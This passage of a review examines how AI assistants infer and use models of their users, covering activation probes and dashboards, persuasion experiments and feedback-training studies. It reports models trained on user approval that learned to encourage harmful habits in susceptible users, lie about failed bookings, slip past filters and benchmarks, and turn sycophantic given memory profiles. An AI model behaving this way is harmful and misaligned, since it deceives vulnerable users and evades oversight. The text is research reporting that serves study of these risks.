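The models playing users also differed in how they responded to the assistant's memory. In some conversations, the assistant had five facts about the user from supposed earlier sessions, and the user did not know this. Users played by GPT-6.1 Sol asked how the assistant knew something in 9.4% of their messages, and those played by GPT-6-luna did so in 7.7%. Users played by the other two models showed little reaction. Someone who asks this question has noticed the assistant's model of them and begun to form a second-order model, but designers can't determine from these simulations how many people would do so.

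In Wang and Goel's framework, each party influences the other, but in these conversations the influence ran mostly from user to assistant. Assistants presented themselves as having a mind 10.9 points more often just after a user had treated them that way, while the reverse effect was 2.1 points. Some of this difference arises because a question about the assistant's view invites an answer beginning with "I think".

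### What simulated users can establish

Simulated users make some experiments possible that would be impractical or wrong with people. Researchers cannot randomly assign attachment anxiety to a person, and it would be unethical to pair someone in distress with an assistant instructed to put the user's comfort first and not to suggest other help. Yan and colleagues included this pairing because no person would be exposed to it. The researcher also writes the simulated user's goal, and so can check whether an assistant inferred it correctly. With people, researchers must rely on what participants report, as Chen and colleagues did.

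Simulations are most useful for finding faults. If an assistant forgets a correction that a simulated user has stated plainly, developers can fix the problem before anyone uses the assistant. Success is harder to interpret, because a system that works well with simulated users may still struggle with people who are vague, impatient or inconsistent. Yan and colleagues cite research that found simulated users to be more cooperative than people and more alike in style.

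Simulations are also a poor guide to how large an effect will be. According to Yan and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues ran a simulation alongside a study with people and found that the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people than to the simulated users. This casts doubt on Yan and colleagues' own finding that the assistant's social style barely changed how users treated it, and they warn against taking that finding as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe. Simulated and human results also differed in the study by Gong and colleagues, where ratings of simulated conversations favoured the modified versions of GPT-4o more clearly than participants did.

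Simulated users also make it harder to measure how well an assistant models people. If a similar language model plays the user, the assistant may predict its partner well because the two behave similarly. The Overcooked agents that trained only with copies of themselves had the same weakness. Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by always using different models for the two sides, but models from different companies may still resemble each other more than they resemble people.

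Researchers can guard against some of these errors by using several user models, reporting the results for each separately and treating an effect as doubtful if it appears with only one. However many they use, they still need human participants to answer questions about the user's own mind, such as whether a programmer ends up with a more accurate idea of what her assistant can do. These conversations also lasted ten exchanges at most, while dependence on an assistant can take many sessions to develop.

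## Measuring and displaying the user model inside a language model

Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing, and so does a chatbot writing in Portuguese. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT addressed a user as a man, even while helping her pick clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg suspected that ChatGPT represents the user's gender in every language, but that this doesn't show in English.

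Viégas and Wattenberg proposed that chatbots have a live dashboard, like the gauges in a car, that displays the user model and the *system model*. The system model is the network's representation of itself, which might include whether it is currently writing fiction or fact. They called their essay speculative and had no specific evidence that any large system contained either model. A year later, they and a group of colleagues built a working dashboard for the user model.

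### How a probe reads the user model

A chatbot can represent its user without a stored profile. A language model computes its activations from the text of the conversation. A beginner's messages tend to continue differently from an expert's, so activations that distinguish the two help the model predict text. When the programmer asks her short, basic question about refunds, the assistant's activations may already differ from those a more expert question would produce.

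A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that estimates one attribute of the user from these activations. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They collect conversations and label each with the user's attribute, such as "beginner" or "expert".
2. They run each conversation through the language model and record the activations at one point in the text.
3. They give each activation a weight, choosing the weights that best separate the labels.
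4. They test the probe on conversations that they held back from step 3.

Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe's weights for "expert" were 1.5 and 0.5. The weighted sum would be 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻²·⁵), converts this to a 92% probability that the activations come from an expert's conversation.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the user model inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model now several generations old, using 5,120 activations at a time. They had no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", or its equivalent for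 another attribute, to each conversation and recorded the activations at the end of that sentence.

| Attribute | Categories | Accuracy on held-out conversations | Success at changing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 97% |

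High accuracy doesn't show that the probe has found a model of the user. In a talk, Viégas (2024) gave the example of the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which led the probe to predict a wealthy user. The probe may have learned to associate certain words with wealth. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes were using more than the raw words. Even so, the language model might not use this information when it writes its answer.

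### Does changing the representation change the answer?

The last column of the table comes from a test of this. Chen and colleagues asked the model 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They used a technique called *steering*: while the model wrote its answer, they pushed its activations in the direction a probe associated with one kind of user, then repeated the question and pushed the other way. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to the two kinds of user, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. For this test, the researchers trained a second set of probes, which were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes but better at changing the answers.

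Some of the changes affected content as well as tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its user model towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

Steering can change a model's answers, but it may alter activations much more than ordinary conversation does. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, therefore measured the activation differences that conversations produce. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as slang or a mention of a holiday, then asked five models for film recommendations. Where the cues changed the recommendations, larger activation differences generally accompanied larger changes, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the activation difference often suppressed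 a cue's effect better than instructing the model to ignore demographics. But whether the researchers could remove one cue's effect without disturbing another's depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

Being able to read an attribute also doesn't guarantee being able to change it. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the probe with a *decoder*, a second language model that takes in the first model's activations and answers questions about them in words. A decoder that used activations from a single layer read attributes about as well as one that used all layers, but was much worse at steering the model.

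### What people did with the dashboard

Chen and colleagues built their probes into a chat interface called TalkTuner. A panel beside the conversation showed the model's current estimate of each user attribute, with a confidence percentage. Users could fix an attribute at a chosen value and regenerate the answer. Nineteen people asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, once with an ordinary chat window, once with the panel and once with the panel and its controls.

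After six turns, the chatbot's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. This is not evidence that it could tell one participant from another, because the participants were so alike. All had degrees, and only two were over 35. If those two were under 65, calling every participant an adult graduate and tossing a coin for gender would have been right about 83% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair, because the chatbot had no information about whom the researchers had recruited. Over whole conversations, its guesses were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

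Many participants changed the settings to see what would happen, and nearly half identified biased answers. When one man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers with the gender set to male. One woman who got better answers this way said she was sad that the better settings did not match who she was.

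Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate. Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences, and seven worried about privacy, some because advertisers might use the information. Most still wanted the panel. One said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 and to use the controls at 6.0.

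Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were correct. That is a doubtful basis for trust, since a chatbot can guess a user's age correctly and still give wrong information about flights. The study didn't measure whether the panel led to better advice, or whether it helped people predict what the chatbot would say next, which a more accurate second-order model should let them do.

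### Newer models and real conversations

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) criticise the conversations that Chen and colleagues used for training. A language model told to play a woman tends to write a stereotype of one, so nobody can tell whether the probe has learned to detect women or stereotypes. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, varying what users said about themselves separately from the topics they raised. All three models they tested inferred users' attributes from stereotyped topics, particularly gender and race. For some groups, the topics even outweighed what users had said about themselves at the start. In one example, a model came to represent a man as a woman after he asked about hobbies such as clothing design.

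A dashboard should show what the model infers about the user, whether or not it is true. If the assistant infers that the programmer is a beginner, the panel should read "beginner". Choi and colleagues therefore compared their decoder's output with both the model's behaviour and the facts about the user. In real conversations, the decoder matched the gender implied by Llama-3.1-8B's answers 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time. With a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while two ways of asking directly were right 26% and 6% of the time. Asking a chatbot what it has inferred may therefore become less informative as models improve, at least for attributes they tend to avoid mentioning.

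*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 13 attributes, including education, emotional state, trust in AI and the sophistication of the user's reasoning. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation and used its answers as labels. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 that account for both missed cases and false alarms.

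| Probe | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on stated or stereotyped cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Trained on such cues, tested on natural conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Trained and tested on natural conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The comparison somewhat favours the last row, because those probes were tested on the kind of labels they had learned from. The "natural" text is also less natural than it sounds, since more than half of it consists of prompts designed to get round safety training. Even so, the drop between the first two rows is large enough to cast doubt on any dashboard tested only on artificial conversations.

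Other results depend on the cue as well. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that probes trained on explicit statements also responded to first names, and that these responses were in line with census data. But a name is a much stronger cue than most of what people type. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that probes tested on conversation histories beat simple guessing only in some of the later layers.

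The main finding has held up in newer open models, which also represent attributes of their users and give different answers when these representations are edited. The near-perfect accuracy has not carried over to ordinary conversation. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* found that a user's knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs each occupy several directions in the activations, so a single slider for "expertise" may be too simple.

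The evidence about leading commercial models is less direct because outside researchers generally can't inspect their activations. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied behaviour instead in *user awareness in frontier models*, and found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can report less confidence about their own behaviour when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. Coding tools sometimes make this inference easy by putting the user's email address in the model's context.

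### Correcting what the display shows

If the panel shows "beginner", the programmer immediately sees why the assistant is explaining functions to her, and she can change the setting without describing her experience in a message. Steering may also work where a message fails. Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to restore users' stated identities after stereotyped topics had overridden them.

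When the panel is wrong about a user, either the assistant has misjudged her or the probe has misread the assistant's model of her. If the probe is at fault, she could "correct" an assistant that had judged her accurately. The assistant's replies can help her tell which error occurred. In the dashboard study, one man saw that the panel listed him as a woman, and the chatbot was recommending dresses, which suggests that the assistant had misjudged him.

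A correction can also change more than the user intended. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute in Llama 3.1, the model changed 78% of its answers about that attribute, but also 37% of its answers about the others. By setting her expertise to "high", the programmer might alter what the assistant assumes about her income or mood. Accurate settings don't guarantee good answers either, since some women got better answers when they set their gender to male. They could see the unfairness in the panel, but they still had to choose between an accurate profile and a better answer, and only the developer can remove the need to choose.

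A display also creates a privacy risk, because showing an inference requires the software to turn activations into a plain label, which the operator can store or sell. Holmov and colleagues warn that others could use their method to profile people. Developers could reduce the risk by discarding the labels after each conversation and showing only attributes that matter to the task. Some users may not want to see even those attributes. Viégas and Wattenberg expected that an accurate estimate of a programmer's skill would reassure some people and insult others.

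Some people will never look at the panel. A researcher asked participants in the dashboard study to think aloud with the panel in front of them, so their interest is a poor guide to daily use. People who do look may still miss errors, since students in Wang and Goel's research accepted false descriptions of their own personalities. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest drawing attention to sudden changes and to negative judgements of the user, much as a car has a warning light for low fuel. Choi and colleagues suggest guardrails that stop a model from adapting to attributes the user did not mean to disclose, which would also protect people who ignore the panel.

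### Memory pages

Several current assistants already let users inspect part of the user model. A settings page lists facts saved from earlier conversations, and users can edit or delete them. (A later section covers whether such memories make assistants more sycophantic.)

| | Memory page | Dashboard of activations |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Saved facts, as text | Estimates of what the model infers now |
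| Main source of error | The saved fact is false or out of date | The probe misreads the model |
| What a correction changes | The text that later conversations start from | The activations behind the next answer |
| What it leaves out | Inferences from saved facts and from the current conversation | Any attribute without a probe |

Memory pages are easier to trust because a user can check a sentence about herself without relying on a probe. The programmer's page might correctly list her name and her work on the refund code. But it would not show that the assistant had taken her for a beginner because of the question she asked this morning, and deleting entries would not correct that assumption. The model could also infer her gender or race from her name, and the page wouldn't list those inferences.

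For an inference like this one, the assistant could begin its reply by saying that it assumes she is new to the language. She would see this without opening a panel and could correct it in her next message. However, what a model writes about its user may differ from what its activations represent, so developers would still need probes or behavioural tests to check that the two agree.

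## Persuasion experiments with and without personal information

An AI system could use what it knows about a user to change her mind. To measure how much this knowledge helps, researchers have a language model argue for a position and randomly vary whether it receives information about the person it is addressing. Language models have been persuasive in these experiments, but personal information has added little, or its effect has been too uncertain to rely on.

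### How to isolate the effect of personal information

Suppose researchers measure people's support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after showing them a message. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Writer of the message | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| A person | 5 |
| An AI without information about the reader | 9 |
| An AI with information about the reader | 10 |

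The AI with personal information beats the human writer by five points, but the information accounts for only one of them. The other four come from whatever makes the AI persuasive to everybody, such as a good supply of facts. An experiment can't separate these effects without the middle row, the AI without personal information. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, every group that read an AI's arguments got a personalised version, and only the control group's neutral texts were the same for everyone. That design can compare ways of training a model but can't measure what personalisation adds.

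Some researchers add a group whose messages the AI tailors to the wrong attributes. If those messages persuade people just as well, the effect of correctly tailored messages doesn't come from an accurate user model.

An AI given no personal information still learns about the person from her replies during a conversation. The activation studies found that language models infer attributes such as age and education from ordinary text. Experiments with conversations therefore measure how much the supplied information adds to what the person reveals, which may be less than the value of the whole user model.

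### GPT-4 in debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debate allowed ten minutes for opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions. Half of the 600 debates paired a person with GPT-4, and the other half paired two people. In half of the debates of each kind, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

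The table compares the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent. The baseline is a debate against a person who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

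*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites 81.2% as the effect of personalisation, but that figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with a human debater. The effect of the six facts comes from comparing the last two rows. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the odds were about 49% higher when GPT-4 had the facts.

The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error and corrected the p-value to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Leaving ties aside, the result implies that GPT-4 with personal information would be more persuasive in about 60% of comparisons, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personal information and with none. It compared only about 150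 debates of each kind, too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

It is also unclear how the facts would have helped. GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different points. The choice of points could matter a great deal, because they had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage.

### Tailored political messages

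*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an earlier and larger experiment, with 8,587 participants, that used single messages. GPT-4 wrote short political messages on four issues, some tailored to as many as nine of the reader's attributes. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

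| Issue | Not tailored | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, tailoring did not make messages significantly more or less persuasive. Giving GPT-4 nine of the reader's attributes instead of one made no significant difference either. On China and NATO, tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than untailored ones. A wrong user model did seem to make messages less persuasive, since untailored messages moved opinion about twice as far as those tailored to the wrong attributes.

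As in the formal models, extra information can't lower the best result a persuader could achieve. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, therefore suggests asking which kind of personalisation works best and by how much. GPT-4 did worse on two issues, presumably because it used the information badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have been wrong about what different groups believe, or reduced each group to its most typical member. A message that treats a reader as a stereotype could easily put her off.

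This makes the result weak evidence about what a better model could do with the same data. Teeny and Matz warned against treating it as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* and said they expected later experiments to find some benefit.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Teeny and Matz had found more promising results in their own research. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), they used GPT-3 to write pairs of iPhone advertisements, one for people high in a personality trait, such as extraversion, and one for people low in it. Participants rated which advertisement was more effective, then completed a personality questionnaire.

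In a sample of 471 people, those who scored higher on extraversion, conscientiousness or openness tended to prefer the advertisement written for people with that trait. Agreeableness made no difference. The pattern was similar when the researchers disclosed that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities. Matz and colleagues report that personalised messages had more influence than others across all four of their studies, which together had 1,788 participants and also covered exercise and climate policy.

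The iPhone results show that the same advertisement suits some people better than others, which is necessary for tailoring to work. They don't show how much tailoring adds, because participants chose between two tailored advertisements and did not see a good general one. Participants also judged the advertisements' effectiveness instead of buying anything, and these judgments may not match what people buy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust in it and the empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity.

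### Personal information compared with other sources of persuasion

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers supplied personal information in three ways:

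- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included these and nine further details, such as age, party and political knowledge.
- They used a *reward model*, which predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind, to choose among candidate replies with the same details in view.

Averaged over the three methods, personal information increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The effect did not exceed one point with any method. The average conversation in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal information increased the effect of a conversation by about 5%.

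| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a single message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.5 |
| A reward model to choose replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information | 0.4 |

The rows are not directly comparable, since ten times the computing power costs far more than a questionnaire. The contrast is also smaller for commercial models, where choosing replies with a reward model added only about 0.6 points. Still, the study is large enough to rule out a substantial average benefit from the personal information it used.

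The number of checkable claims the AI made mattered most, and each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points. The researchers also tested different instructions for the models, including two strategies that depend on understanding the other person. In one, the model draws out the person's views before arguing, and in the other it appeals to the person's moral values. Both were significantly less persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

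### When AI persuaded better than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. On policy questions, the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead but did not remove it.

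None of the four experiments compared an AI with personal information to one without it, so they can't establish whether that information contributed to the AI's advantage, but they do suggest that something else explains it. In one condition, the researchers made the AI write at about the speed and length of a human debater. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The slower AI had just as many exchanges in which to learn about the person, so knowing the person can't have been enough to give it an advantage.

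The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

The AI also did better at raising money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve. Language models also outperform humans in donation appeals across levels of personalisation, according to the title of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026). Both results are again comparisons between AI and people, so neither shows how much personal information about the donor helps an AI.

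### Why the results differ

Chance could explain much of the difference between the studies' results on political opinions. The debate experiment's margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one in the 2025 study. Where the two seem to conflict, the larger study deserves more weight.

The personal information may also have been of little use. Age and party are weak guides to what will persuade a particular person, and an AI can learn more by asking her in conversation. In the 2025 study, participants without personalisation could explain their views over several exchanges, which would have made the supplied information partly redundant. But redundancy can't explain the result for single messages, where GPT-4 had no other information about the reader and the supplied information still did not help.

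Another possibility is that making many claims substitutes for knowing which one will work. Suppose an AI has ten arguments and only one of them would persuade the programmer to approve a change. If it has room for two and chooses at random, it includes the right one 20% of the time. If information about her narrows the choice to four, that rises to 50%. With room for all ten, it always includes the right one, so the information makes no difference.

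Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one of several possible reasons why messages with more claims are more persuasive. If it is correct, personal information should help most when messages are short, as GPT-4's were in the debates. The single political messages were also fairly short, so they are evidence against this explanation. One could test it directly by giving personal information to half of the slowed-down AIs in the 2026 experiment.

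The benefit of personal information probably also depends on the outcome being measured. People can want different things from a phone, so an advertisement that emphasises the right feature may have an advantage. By contrast, Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages usually affect different groups in similar ways. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined only seven studies, which measured outcomes as different as changes in attitude, intentions, compliance and ratings of the message. A result for one of these may not hold for another. For political opinions, the evidence suggests a small benefit from basic personal information, but it does not establish how much such information helps to sell products or raise donations.

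### Accurate argument and manipulation

Measures of attitude change can't distinguish accurate argument from manipulation that bypasses a person's reasoning, so it matters whether researchers also checked what the AI said. The two large studies of conversations did, but the debate and microtargeting experiments report no such check.

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

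Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (correlation 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. Users therefore can't rely on their own judgement to protect them from a persuasive assistant that makes false claims.

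Checking an AI's facts can't rule out manipulation, because an AI can mislead with true statements. Personal information could make this easier by helping the AI choose the true statements most likely to persuade a user. Neither of the large studies reports whether personal information made the AI's selection of facts more one-sided. Researchers could test this by showing participants the omitted facts afterwards and asking whether they still held their new opinion.

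In the personality study, disclosing that advertisements had been tailored did not significantly change how well the matched ones worked. This is some evidence that they do not work only because people are unaware of the tailoring. But disclosing that an advertisement suits extraverts is milder than telling a user which of her private worries an assistant has just used.

In all these experiments, researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The next section discusses whether ordinary training can lead a model to manipulate users without such instructions.

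### Assistants that know a user well

None of these experiments tested an assistant that had worked with someone for months. The AI had no history with the participants, and the personal information was a few survey answers or, at most, an opinion with reasons for it. Most conversations lasted less than 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion might work differently within an existing relationship or over repeated conversations.

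A long-term assistant would have better information than a survey provides. A survey might record that the programmer is 34 and has a degree, whereas her assistant may have learned that she approves changes more readily late on a Friday, and which arguments have failed with her before. Because it had been right about her code, she might also trust it on subjects where it had no track record. On the other hand, long experience could give her a more accurate model of the assistant, including its habit of presenting only one side. The existing experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

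Researchers could test this by adapting their usual design. Volunteers who already use an assistant with a memory would discuss an issue with it, after being randomly assigned to one of three groups. The assistant could consult what it had stored about them in the first group but not in the second. In the third, it would use an invented memory, to show whether accuracy matters. This would isolate the effect of the stored information but not of trust, because all three groups would already know the assistant. A fourth group could talk to an unfamiliar assistant that had received their stored information.

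Such an experiment would need to run for months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A long-term assistant could raise the subject again before the effect faded, but no participant in these experiments had a second conversation designed to do that.

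## Training and memory experiments on what models do with knowledge of a user

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told an AI to change people's minds. A model can also learn to influence its users without being told to if its training rewards their approval, and it may agree with them more once it has a record of who they are. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and have also trained a model to predict its user's reactions so that it could do its task better.

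### Training on user approval

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what else such training might teach. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model to make highly rated replies more likely, then collected a new batch.

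| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

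These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. This is unrealistic for emotional support, so the researchers reduced the share of susceptible users in that setting. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The model also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. This resembles the earlier invented example of an assistant that flatters only its trusting users.

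The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, and they acknowledge that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many people would reward harmful replies or how clearly they would reveal themselves. Williams and colleagues cite related evidence from a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct.

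It is also unclear whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. They had not trained it on written reasoning, so the approval training had apparently distorted its reasoning as well. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence of intent.

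### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Most of the harmful behaviour remained, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

They then used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. In the emotional-support and political settings, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

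Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original, and adding safety examples made trained models look better without removing the behaviour. A general benchmark probably contains few of the cues that trigger behaviour aimed at a small group, and a system that models people could also model the people who test it.

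Language model judges could spot the overt cases but sometimes missed the subtle ones. They also had to examine conversations like those used in training, which outside testers may not have.

### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

An assistant can treat users differently without new training by using what it has stored about them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot, about 90 messages per person. They then gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The forum's members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

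The models answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows the percentage of replies that were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points when the researchers added context.

| Model | No context | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
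| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The changes are less precise than they look. The regression allows the effect to vary with gender and politics, so each figure strictly describes only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberal. But the effect did not vary significantly with either characteristic.

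Much of the effect of past conversations may have nothing to do with the user. When the researchers substituted unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The researchers also measured how accurately two of the models could describe the student's personality, and found that this accuracy made no significant difference.

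The memory profiles had larger effects on three models, but they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may itself have made the models more likely to agree. Testing the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help separate the effect of the profile from that of the instruction.

### Agreement, framing and tone

An assistant can adapt the level of its answer, leaving out the lesson on functions because the programmer knows her language. It can also adapt its verdict, approving her refund code because she is proud of it, or give a correct answer framed to suit the user's opinions. Jain and colleagues measured this framing separately. Two of the models explained policies on ten political topics, with and without access to a student's past conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views.

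The explanations matched more closely when the model had the conversations and could also describe the student's politics accurately. The conversations alone were not enough. Each additional point of accuracy on a five-point scale was associated with a rise in matching, on a four-point scale, of 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The students gave both ratings, so part of this link may come from some students rating generously on both scales. Still, the link suggests that a model needs to know a user's views to frame facts to suit her, whereas it can tell her she did nothing wrong without knowing anything about her.

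*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, covers another kind of agreement, in which the assistant confirms a memory it doesn't have. Suppose the programmer says, "As I told you, partial refunds need a manager's approval." If the assistant has no record of this but agrees that she said it, she will wrongly believe that it knows the rule, which makes her second-order model less accurate.

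### Forgetting as a remedy

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models lists of invented user memories and asked them questions that called for an objective answer. A model failed if it deferred to a belief or trait in those memories. The median failure rate was about 98%.

That figure is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. A model that gave a bad answer half the time would fail 88% of such tests (1 − 0.5³). However, turning the memories off reduced failures substantially, so the memories contributed to them.

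The test also measured how often models used a memory that was irrelevant to the topic and how often they failed to use one that would have helped. The table gives the failure rates for four of the models, all of which now have successors.

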